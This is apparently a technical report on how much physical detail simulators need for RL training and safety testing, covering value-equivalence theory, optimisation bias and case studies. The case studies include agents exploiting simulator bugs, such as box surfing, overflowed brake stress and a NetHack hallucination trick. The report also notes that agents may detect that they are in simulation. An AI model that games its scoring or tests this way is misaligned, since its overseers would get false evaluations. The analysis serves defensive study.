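Total variation is a poor measure for physical motion because it ignores distance. If a simulator with no randomness puts a robot's hand a hundredth of a millimetre from where it really goes, the two distributions don't overlap and $e$ is 1. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far, on average, one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the policy's value changes by at most 0.01 for each millimetre the hand moves, and the simulator misplaces the hand by 0.1 mm per step.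 With $\gamma = 0.99$, the corresponding bound is $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 100$, or about 0.1 on a scale of 100.

This much better figure depends on the value changing smoothly with position. The formula that Dann and colleagues give for the rate of change holds only if one step, including the policy's response, stretches the gap between neighbouring states by less than a factor of $1/\gamma$, about 1.01 here. A toppling robot exceeds that limit, and so does a foot that either catches the edge of a stair or misses it. Safety tests are most often about these motions.

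Safety claims also need far smaller errors than claims about average performance. If $e = 0.001$ and a run lasts 100 steps, the overlap argument guarantees only that the two distributions still share 90.5% of their probability. A policy that never crashes in simulation could crash in up to 9.5% of real runs. To guarantee fewer than one crash in a million runs, $e$ would have to be about $10^{-8}$, and checking a single state and action to that precision would take hundreds of millions of trials. The lemma still shows which quantities matter and how errors accumulate, but choosing between two simulators requires knowing which errors affect the result.

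### Merging states with the same prospects

One approach is to drop the distinctions that a simulator can lose without changing any decision. A state abstraction does this by merging states into groups and treating each group as one state. Bisimulation, the strictest common rule, merges two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group.

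The definition refers to the groups it defines, but a simple procedure can find them. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes how to start with every state in one group, then split any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching some other group. Each split can expose new differences, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. The result is the smallest model that satisfies the rule.

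An example from Ferns and colleagues shows how strongly the reward affects which states can merge. There are four states, $s$, $t$, $u$ and $v$, and a single action. If no state carries a reward, all four merge into one. If $v$ has any reward, it must stay separate, and $s$ and $t$ can merge only if their chances of reaching it are exactly equal. Suppose that $v$ is a collision. If the reward ignores collisions, the theory permits a simulator without them, and every value that simulator predicts will be correct.

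Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought rules like this into a common framework. Coarser rules than bisimulation can merge two states with different dynamics if each action has the same value in both, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. This preserves the best policy but may give the wrong value for any other policy. Testers are usually evaluating one of those other policies, since a trained policy is seldom optimal.

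Exact merging is rarely available in a physical simulator. As Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out, it offers no savings where no two situations are exactly alike. Measured probabilities also contain errors, and a tiny change in one can split a group. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no rule with a distance between states:

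$$d(s,t) = \max_{a}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,|r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, K_d\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\,T(\cdot \mid t,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $K_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. One can compute the distances by starting them all at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. States at distance zero are exactly those that bisimulation merges. The best achievable values of any two states differ by at most $d(s,t)/(1-\gamma)$.

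Let $v$ be a collision that costs 1 on every later step and $u$ a safe arrival, both permanent. By the formula, the distance between them is 1. Let $s$ and $t$ be two doorways where the robot has a 1.0% and a 1.2% chance of colliding, respectively, and otherwise arrives safely. Bisimulation treats the doorways as different states, although the distance between them is only $0.99 \times 0.002$, or about 0.002. Merging them changes the expected cost by at most 0.2 on a scale of 100.

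But the same tolerance would merge a doorway that has no collisions with one that has two per thousand passes. A team that sets its tolerance as a fraction of the total reward can therefore fail to distinguish a safe doorway from a dangerous one.

*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, by the same three researchers, extends the distances to continuous states such as positions and speeds. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) covers the undiscounted case, which suits safety measures that should count a late accident as heavily as an early one. However, a guarantee for a model built by merging known states may not apply to a model fitted to incomplete recordings. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) note in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* that the usual guarantees were missing for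 models fitted this way. If a log omits motor temperature, for example, consecutive records all depend on the same hidden temperature, so the modeller cannot treat them as independent samples.

### Models that agree where it matters

Merging states is only one way to simplify. A simulator can keep every variable and still get the motion wrong in ways that do not affect the decision. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this kind of adequacy through the calculation a planner repeats when it evaluates a policy $\pi$. Given any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the calculation returns

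$$B_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

where the average covers the policy's choice of action and the model's next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they return the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a gust leaves a drone one metre to the left or right of its path with equal probability, but the simulator always leaves it on the path. If the function depends only on battery charge, the two models give the same answer. The answers also match if the function rises linearly from left to right, because the two real outcomes average to the simulated one. The answers differ if there is a wall a metre to the left and the function counts collisions.

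The set of acceptable models shrinks as the model has to be right for more policies and functions. In a world with 100 states, each action's distribution of next states contains 99 free numbers. Requiring the right answer for ten independent functions fixes ten combinations of those numbers and leaves 89 for the modeller to choose. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the model has to be right for every policy and every function of the state, only the exact model qualifies.

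They also show that fitting a simulator as closely as possible to recorded transitions can miss a model that is adequate for the task. When a class of models is too simple to match everything, the best overall fit compromises between details that matter to the task and details that don't. The same class may contain a model that handles the task exactly but fits the recordings less well.

Grimm and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting models on small tasks, including moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They gathered data with random actions, fitted a model of limited capacity, planned a policy in it and scored that policy in the original environment. Models fitted for value equivalence generally led to better policies. The advantage was especially large when the models were most restricted, as they are for anyone who has to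 leave out most of physics. The experiments show how to use limited capacity, but the environments were all computer programs, so it remains open whether the advantage would carry over to a physical machine.

### Four standards for a simulator

Dann and colleagues arrange the possible requirements from the strongest to the weakest.

| What must match | Requirement | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
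| Trajectories | Whole sequences of states and actions have the right probabilities under every policy. | Only what the state description leaves out |
| Single steps | Next states have the right probabilities wherever the relevant policies go. | Transitions in places those policies never visit |
| Value of every policy in a class | Each policy collects the right total reward. | Anything that leaves those totals unchanged |
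| Best value only | The highest achievable total is right. | Which policy achieves it |

The top two requirements are close, since a simulator that gets every step right also gets the trajectories right. The last requirement is too weak for safety work. Suppose a robot can cross a river by a safe bridge or by a tunnel that floods, and the simulator has swapped the two. The best value in the simulator is still correct, but the policy trained there sends the robot through the tunnel.

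A television showing static illustrates the difference between matching trajectories and matching values. Random static makes up much of a camera's view of the room, so a simulator that omits it fails the trajectory standard badly. But if the task is to carry a cup across the room, Dann and colleagues count the simulator as perfect, because every policy earns the same total reward with or without the static. Fitting a simple model to the recordings could even do harm, because the model's limited capacity might go to representing the screen instead of the cup. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise criticises conventional model fitting for representing aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

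In this example, the totals match only for policies that do the same thing whatever the screen shows. A neural network that steers by camera may swerve when the television picture flickers, even though the flicker would be irrelevant to an ideal agent, and testers cannot discover this in a simulator that omits the television. Missing detail of this sort can also help an agent recognise that it is in a simulation.

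A simulator can also support the right choice while predicting the wrong value. In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) give the condition that the best action in the simulator must also be the best action in the real world, in every state. They tuned a simulator's parameters towards this goal according to how well the trained policy performed in the target environment. In a quadcopter task, the simulator began with half the true mass, and the policy trained in it hovered in the wrong place. Tuning corrected the hovering, even though the simulated mass settled at a value that was still wrong. The target environment was a second copy of the same simulator, which made the test easy.

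Such a simulator is suitable for training but may be unfit for testing. A simulator with the wrong mass can still produce the right hover policy, but its thrust margin will be wrong, and so will its estimate of the chance of surviving a downdraught. A tester needs to know the value of the policy being tested, so the third standard in the table applies.

### Training a simulator against its worst policy

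To meet that standard, the builder has to find the policy for which the simulator is most misleading. Dann and colleagues turn this into a game. One player chooses a policy $\pi$ to make the gap between real and simulated value as large as possible, and the other chooses a simulator to make that largest gap as small as possible:

$$\min_{\text{sim}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big|V_{\pi}^{\text{real}} - V_{\pi}^{\text{sim}}\big|$$

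Searching over all policies directly is impractical. The paper's main theoretical result replaces the search with an ordinary decision problem in the real world, where the reward at each step is the simulator's error, measured by the Wasserstein distance. The gap is at most the largest total error any policy can collect, multiplied by $\gamma$ and by a constant for how quickly values change with the state. Any standard learning algorithm can then look for the simulator's weak points by maximizing this reward.

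Dann and colleagues describe the two problems as equivalent, but their theorem proves only the upper limit, so the policy that collects the most error need not be the one whose value is most wrong. In their television example, a simulator that omits the static is wrong about the screen at every step. An agent rewarded for finding errors can therefore collect them by watching the television, although the omission does not change the value of carrying the cup. The search is efficient only if someone first decides which errors count.

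In each round of the method, a network called a critic estimates where the simulator's predictions differ most from real transitions, a policy gathers new data in those places, and the simulator learns from that data. In a demonstration, an agent had to pass through a narrow gap in a wall, where a wind pushed it downwards. Random exploration had hardly sampled the gap. The critic flagged the gap after the first round, sampling then concentrated there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

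Dann and colleagues then tried five simulated machines, from a pendulum to a running robot, with initial data that under-represented difficult events such as ground contact and joints hitting their limits. Compared with conventional fitting, their method reduced the prediction error in the difficult regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. The average error also fell for four of the five machines. For the pendulum it rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. A safety tester would often accept that trade-off, although the method would fail a comparison based on average accuracy. But the conventional models were trained only on the biased initial data, so some of the improvement may come simply from training on better examples.

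A further experiment tested how well the resulting policies performed. Each method had a million steps in the target environment to build a simulator, and a new policy then trained entirely inside that simulator. On four control tasks, policies from the error-seeking method came close to the best possible return. When the simulator's data came from ordinary reward-seeking, the policies failed on three of the four. The final simulators could be fitted conventionally to the data that the error-seeking policy had collected, so much of the benefit seems to come from choosing where to gather data. The target environment was again a simulator, MuJoCo, standing in for the real world.

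The procedure would be harder to carry out on a physical machine, because it sends the agent into situations whose outcomes nobody can yet predict. Dann and colleagues also restrict the search, in practice, to policies that remain competent at the task. They give a robot's chaotic motion after a fall as an example of detail not worth modelling. That makes sense if the aim is to keep the robot walking, but the motion after a fall may determine whether the robot injures anyone.

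### Adequate for which agent, and for which measure

Every criterion for leaving out physical detail depends on a set of policies and a reward, so a team that calls its simulator adequate has to specify both. A test of one finished policy needs only that policy in the set, while training needs a much larger set that covers whatever the learning algorithm might try. For example, a simulator that correctly predicts how often a cautious driving policy crashes can be badly wrong about the policy that the next round of training produces.

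A simulator can also become inadequate when the agent becomes more capable. Grimm and colleagues show that a model needs to be right only for the policies and value functions that the agent can represent. If an agent treats all wet roads the same, it cannot benefit from a simulator that distinguishes a thin film of water from a deep puddle. An agent with a larger network might learn to drive faster on the thin film, and its safety would then depend on a difference that the simulator previously didn't need to model.

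The choice of reward matters just as much. For example, a delivery robot's reward might depend only on how quickly parcels arrive. When the robot bumps into someone, the simulator stops it for two seconds, which is the correct average delay, but calculates no contact force. The simulator then predicts the delivery reward correctly for every policy in the class but provides no information about injuries. A policy that saves time by brushing past people could look excellent in both training and testing.

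A safety measure that is absent from the reward therefore needs its own check. The team can define the measure as a number, such as 1 for every contact above a given force, and compare its expected total in the simulator and in the world, as it would for a reward. The simulator will usually need extra variables to calculate the measure. If it predicts both the reward and the measure correctly for a policy, it also predicts any weighted sum of them correctly, so the team does not have to repeat the comparison each time it changes the penalty for a contact.

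Measures that are not sums require the simulator's state to record more information. A simulator can have the right average contact force but the wrong probability of a force large enough to break a bone, or the right number of minor overheating events but the wrong probability that ten of them fall in the same hour. The team can turn such an outcome into a cost by assigning a cost of 1 when it first occurs, but the state must then record whatever the outcome depends on, such as peak force or accumulated heat. Without that record, a simulator can match every average the team checks and still give the wrong probability of injury.

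## How optimisation finds a simulator's errors

A simulator can predict the value of most policies accurately and still be badly wrong about the one that training produces. Training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated value. That value is the policy's real value plus the simulator's error, so training favours policies whose value the simulator overestimates as well as policies that are good.

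### A thousand equally good policies

Suppose that 1,000 policies all have a real value of 0, and that the simulator adds to each an independent error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This simulator is unbiased, because its errors average out across the policies. But the highest of 1,000 such draws is 3.2 on average, so the winner looks about 3.2 points better than it is. The figure grows with the number of policies in the search:

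| Policies compared | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

For $N$ policies the average never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which grows slowly as $N$ increases. Doubling the size of the simulator's errors doubles the overestimate, but getting the same increase by searching more would take roughly ten billion policies. Similar policies also share errors, so a training run that tries a million slight variations makes far fewer than a million independent draws.

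Assuming normally distributed errors is optimistic, though, because a bug in a physics program can be rare and still cause a very large error. If one policy in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 50 points to its score, a search of 1,000 policies has about a 10% chance of including such a policy. A search of 100,000 is almost certain to include one, and it will win by a wide margin.

When policies differ in real value, some of the winner's lead is real. If the real values also have a standard deviation of 1, the winner of 1,000 scores about 4.6, half of it real and half error. Training in a faulty simulator can therefore be worthwhile, even though the final score is an overestimate. A second run in the same simulator would repeat the overestimate, and a separately built simulator removes it only to the extent that its errors are independent of the original's.

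### The simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. They consider a robot whose physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction coefficients, are uncertain. The builder draws $n$ settings of these parameters from a probability distribution, and training looks for the policy with the best average value across them. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, $J(\theta, \xi)$ for its value under one setting and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ for its average over the $n$ settings. The bias is

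$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big] \ge 0$$

The average highest score minus the best policy's true expected value is never negative. In every sample of settings, the highest score is at least as high as the best policy's score. The average highest score is therefore at least as high as the best policy's average score, which equals its true expected value because the sampling errors cancel. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and it applies even when the errors in the parameters are unbiased.

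Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person about to be catapulted straight up from either Mars or Venus who wants to fly as low as possible. The person can adjust only how far the catapult's spring is extended. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that the planets are equally likely and that the height in metres is the square of the difference between the spring setting and a neutral point, which is 0 on Mars and 2 on Venus. The best compromise is a setting of 1, which gives a height of 1 m on either planet.

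Someone who has sampled only one planet will set the spring to the neutral point for that planet and predict a height of 0 m. The best average any setting can achieve is 1 m, so the prediction has a bias of 1 m. In use, the chosen setting gives 0 m on one planet and 4 m on the other, an average of 2 m. The result is worse than predicted by twice the bias, because the prediction is 1 m better than the best achievable average and the chosen setting is 1 m worse than it. With $n$ samples, the average prediction is $1 - 1/n$ metres, so the bias is $1/n$ metres.

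Muratore and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected winning score cannot rise as the number of sampled settings grows. Their training method estimates how far a candidate policy falls short of the best policy for a sample of settings, and stops when that shortfall is small enough. Policies trained this way balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart in the physical world without further training. The guarantee covers only errors that the sampled settings represent. If none of the settings includes a drop in battery voltage, sampling more of them does not reduce the error caused by leaving it out.

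### Free energy and missing costs

A policy can exploit a simulator's errors by using something the simulator wrongly adds, such as energy created by faulty arithmetic, or by taking advantage of something it leaves out, such as wear, drag or a limit on motor torque. A program can catch the added energy by flagging any robot that gains more than its motors supplied. But a robot that runs its gears far too hard may satisfy every equation in the simulator, so people will notice the problem only if they check what the equations omit.

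Many of the best-known examples come from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly copies the highest-scoring designs with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. In one, about work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored some of them on swimming speed. His simulator at first used the Euler method, which assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each time step. This was accurate enough for ordinary motion, but errors built up in fast motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

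A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. If the weight oscillates with angular frequency $\omega$, each Euler step of length $\Delta t$ changes its energy from $E$ to

$$E\,(1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)$$

With steps of 1 ms, a weight that oscillates once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, while one that oscillates ten times a second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it started with. A developer who tested the simulator on slow swimmers would have seen little wrong. Lehman and colleagues say that Sims fixed the error but don't explain how. He probably did it by switching to the method in his published simulator, which is more accurate, estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

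Sims's simulator also mishandled some collisions. Creatures evolved to strike the corners of two of their body parts together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which they assumed were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed these cells out with a strong upward force. The added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To fix this, the researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised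 the minimum size of a robot and changed the rule for choosing the time step.

The most dangerous design can get the best score. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring it on how little mechanical stress it caused. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot. Lehman and colleagues describe no repair, but the experience led to work on using evolution to test software.

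An optimiser can produce equally absurd results without any numerical fault if its objective omits a practical drawback. In another reported case, an evolved lens system met the formal specification and outperformed two earlier families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### The hide-and-seek agents

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could push boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but received no direct reward for doing so.

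After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last new strategy. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this even when the agent wasn't touching the ground. A seeker could therefore stand on a box, grip it and push both itself and the box, which is impossible in the real world.

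*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hiders in the experiment fled across an endless floor and pushed ramps out through the walls. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists a way seekers launched themselves into the air.

| Behaviour | Fault in the simulated world | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers surf on boxes. | Agents can push themselves along without touching the ground. | Hiders learned to lock the boxes before building. |
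| Hiders run away for ever behind a movable wall. | The floor has no edge. | Researchers added walls and a penalty of 10 for straying outside an 18-metre square. |
| Hiders push a ramp through the corner of the play area. | Contact forces fail at certain angles. | No repair reported |
| Seekers run at a wall with a ramp and shoot upwards. | Probably the contact forces again | No repair reported |

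The hiders defended against surfing by locking the boxes, but the physics was still wrong, and they often lacked time to lock every box. Their defence also made surfing less visible. A tester who watched only games between fully trained teams might see hiders locking boxes and miss the physics error that led them to do it.

### Solar panels in mid-air

One case involved both an omitted cost and a numerical error. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model to write and repeatedly revise programs that generate solar-panel structures. A simulator traced sunlight through each structure over one summer day in Boston and scored the structure by the energy it collected. The search selected designs by their simulated scores, just as training selects policies, although there was no controller to train.

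The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Some panels in these designs floated in mid-air so that light could pass underneath. The simulator traced the light but did not require supports, which would have used material and cast shadows. Brenner and colleagues had a coding agent add a check that starts from the panels touching the ground and follows shared corners from one panel to the next. The check heavily penalises any structure with panels it cannot reach this way.

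The next search found an error in the simulation of light. It produced stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. The gaps between them were so small that the program did not register the panels as solid, so light passed through them and several panels could collect the same light. The coding agent and a human expert checked the high-scoring designs for such errors, and the agent patched the simulator or the scoring rule before each new search.

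With these exploits removed, the best design collected 2.9% more energy than the same area of panel arranged as an open cube, a design human researchers had proposed in 2012. The early scores had suggested a far larger improvement. The inspection worked partly because floating panels and microscopic slivers look strange. It might miss a design that saved money by overheating its wiring, because that design could look ordinary.

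### Fixing the bugs one by one

There is good evidence that fixing such errors helps, and a builder might argue that they are all ordinary bugs and that a simulator becomes trustworthy once enough of them are fixed. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a fault in PhysX, a widely used physics engine, to a single threshold that made the engine mishandle very small triangles. In one test, a robot policy placed a can correctly in a basket, but the can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step. The engine had reported that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about two centimetres, though the two were not touching, and had pushed them apart at once. With a lower threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, compared with 89 before, and no can flew out.

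This error counted against the policy. Of its 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 included a false ejection of this kind. When a fixed policy is tested, simulator errors can raise or lower its score. A policy trained in the faulty engine, however, would tend to learn placements that avoid the ejection, along with any that earn undeserved points. The errors that still affect its score after training therefore tend to be those that raise it.

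Repairs may have to continue for a long time. In the toy case, if someone corrects the ten largest errors among the 1,000 policies, the next winner still looks about 2.3 points too good. Real repairs usually do better, because fixing one line of code can correct the scores of many policies. But they can also expose further errors. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch and a team of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. When the physicists patched their model to forbid this, the next search found low energies by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

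A stronger search can also reach errors that a weaker one misses. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argue that a slight mistake in specifying a task may do no harm with a poor learning algorithm, but a very good algorithm finds an intricate way to exploit it. The hide-and-seek experiment fits this argument, since the agents took about 130 million games to learn to lock away the ramps, and runs that used much less data for each learning update never got that far. Anyone who had stopped at those runs would have had no evidence of box surfing.

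Dharna and colleagues describe another example, from the dungeon game NetHack. An agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon, a task at which earlier methods had often failed. Using a new method in which a language model's judgements guided exploration, the agent achieved a 40% success rate by staying on the first level and eating a monster that caused hallucinations. The hallucinations made other monsters appear as random creatures, and the program recorded a success when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. No earlier algorithm tested on the task had found this trick, and the method's developers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more deeply. The fault was in the test of success, not the physics, but a physical simulator can contain errors that are similarly hard to find.

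Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, gives a weaker example in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. He and his colleagues trained a simulated cheetah with model-based learning, in which an agent learns to predict its surroundings and plans with those predictions. After they automatically tuned the algorithm's settings, the cheetah found a flashy way of moving that exploited the simulator. Lambert does not identify the approximation that failed or describe a repair, so it is unclear whether a modest fix would have been enough. The example does suggest a difficulty for model-based learning, since an agent that learns to predict a faulty simulator accurately also learns to predict its faults.

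If one search finds no exploits in a simulator, a different search may still find some. A team that trains for longer or adopts a better algorithm therefore has to look for exploits again, even if it has not changed the simulator.

### Penalising disagreement between models

The problem is especially severe when the simulator is a neural network fitted to recordings, because it can be wrong wherever the recordings are sparse. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent was supposed to dodge fireballs, but in early runs it learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and extinguished fireballs as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that such a policy will fail in the real game, usually because it visits states unlike those in the training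 data.

The main countermeasure is to fit several models to the same recordings, starting each from different random values, and to discourage actions about which they disagree. The models usually make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones where data are scarce. If $u(s,a)$ measures the disagreement about what follows action $a$ in state $s$, training uses the reward

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

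where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To see what this achieves, let $\tilde{V}$ be the simulated value of a policy with the penalty included. Subtracting it from the real value, as in the derivation of the simulation lemma, gives

$$V_{\text{real}}(s) - \tilde{V}(s) = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\lambda u(s,a) + \gamma\,\tilde{\varepsilon}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a)\big(V_{\text{real}}(s') - \tilde{V}(s')\big)\Big]$$

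Here $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ is the error from one simulated step, now calculated with $\tilde{V}$. If the penalty $\lambda u$ is at least as large as $\gamma|\tilde{\varepsilon}|$ for every state and action, the right-hand side cannot be negative. The policy's real value is then at least as high as its penalised score, however strongly that score has been optimised. This guarantee depends on the models' predictions differing by enough wherever they are wrong.

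Choosing the penalty weight $\lambda$ is difficult. Suppose that 900 policies stay in familiar conditions, where the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and 100 enter unfamiliar conditions, where it is 2. Every policy has a real value of 0, and the ensemble measures these standard deviations correctly. Without a penalty, the highest-scoring policy is nearly always an unfamiliar one, and its score is about 5 points too high. With $\lambda = 2$, an unfamiliar policy still usually wins. With $\lambda = 3$, the best unfamiliar policy scores about −1.0 on average and the best familiar one about 0.04, so the search usually chooses a familiar policy. But if the search expands to 100,000 unfamiliar policies, the best of them scores about 2.8 despite the penalty, and wins.

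A larger $\lambda$ would prevent this but would also exclude good policies. Policies that use emergency manoeuvres are especially at risk, because recordings of normal driving contain few of them. A car trained with a heavy penalty might avoid a hard swerve because its models predict different outcomes, even when swerving is the only way to miss a pedestrian.

Disagreement also reveals only the errors that differ between models. Suppose five models score each of the 1,000 policies in the toy case, and training uses their average. If their errors are independent, the winner looks 1.4 points too good instead of 3.2. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all five, the winner looks 2.5 points too good, and the models' disagreement doesn't reveal the shared part of the error.

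Measurements by Zhou and colleagues show how this could happen in a physics engine. They started a simulated can at 300 positions in a basket, without any robot, and counted how often it flew out. In PhysX, it flew out from 91% of the positions. The figure was 90% when they made the can ten times heavier, and also when they made the engine spend more iterations on solving the contact. The members of an ensemble built by varying those two settings would have agreed almost exactly on how often the can flies out. In MuJoCo, which separates overlapping objects more gradually, the can flew out from only 5% of the positions with the default settings. A useful ensemble may therefore need engines that handle contact differently, as well as different settings of one engine.

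Comparing physics engines, even varied ones, does not reveal an effect that they all omit, such as gear wear. Slamming a robot's joints back and forth can then carry no penalty, and a search that avoids motions on which the engines disagree may be more likely to choose it.

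## Experiments with less and more detail

A builder who cannot remove a simulator's errors can try to keep the agent from benefiting from them. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, a roboticist at the University of Sussex, used this idea to build simulators that left out almost everything, and his robots still worked. Since then, researchers have trained physical robots in both very crude and very detailed simulators, with results that seem to conflict.

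### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, begins with the behaviour the robot has to learn. The simulation's builder lists the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough to support that behaviour, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. Jakobi calls this list the base set. The simulation also needs values for everything else the robot might sense or touch, and he calls these implementation aspects. A controller can come to depend on these values even though they have no basis in reality.

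Suppose the builder knows only that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. That range belongs to the base set. The program still has to return particular numbers, and if it always returns 7, a controller may come to rely on that value.

Jakobi's rule is to vary every implementation aspect at random between trials, so widely that a controller relying on it will do badly in some of them. Because a controller's score is its average over several trials, selection favours controllers that ignore the implementation aspects. The builder also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the model of it may be wrong. Jakobi hypothesises that, with enough variation, inaccuracy does not stop a successful controller from transferring, though inaccuracy may stop the search from finding one.

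He tested the method on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, whose infrared sensors detect walls up to about 8 cm away. The robot drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze and passed a light on its left or right. At the junction it had to turn to the side where the light had been, so its controller had to remember that side.

Jakobi modelled the T-maze using only straight corridors, because the robot's sensors had such a short range that nearly every part of the maze was indistinguishable from an endless corridor. The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two look-up tables, one with 72 numbers for the robot's movement and one with 80 for its distance from the walls. When the simulated robot had gone far enough down the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has the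 opening it came through. Jakobi treated the sensor readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect. The program made them high in some trials and low or random in others, so a controller that used them would fail.

Jakobi also varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 cm, along with their length, the robot's starting angle, how much its wheels pulled to one side and how its sensors responded. Evolving a controller took about four hours on a workstation, compared with more than 17 months of continuous trials on a real robot. He then ran one evolved controller on the Khepera 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It performed the task satisfactorily every time, even though the 11 cm corridor was narrower than any used in training.

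After sixty successes, the failure rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Jakobi also counted a transfer as successful if the robot did its task in reality, even if it moved differently than in simulation. That standard suits training but not testing, because a simulator that returns arbitrary readings at the junction cannot be used to predict how close the robot will come to the corner.

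Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) applies the method to a robot with eight legs and 16 motors. Modelling everything such a robot can do would be very hard, because its legs can clash and its belly can drag along the ground. None of this happens when it walks properly, so Jakobi made the simulator match reality only for proper walking. In the simulator, each leg added to the robot's speed in proportion to how low it was, even if it was in the air. This is physically absurd, but under that rule the fastest robot lifts its legs high while they swing back into position, as a real robot should.

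Jakobi states that the evolved controllers walked and avoided obstacles on the real robot. He gives no measurements, because the robot had no sensors to record the position of its legs. A simulator of this kind can be used to train a robot to walk, but it does not model what happens when the robot stumbles.

### Noise that a controller can use

Jakobi insisted on varying conditions between trials because of an earlier experiment. For *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a careful simulation of the Khepera robot from measurements. They evolved controllers in it for two tasks at three levels of sensor and motor noise, running the search five times for each combination. Then they rated, out of ten, how closely each controller's behaviour on the robot matched its behaviour in simulation.

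| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double the measured level | 6.8 | 5.4 |

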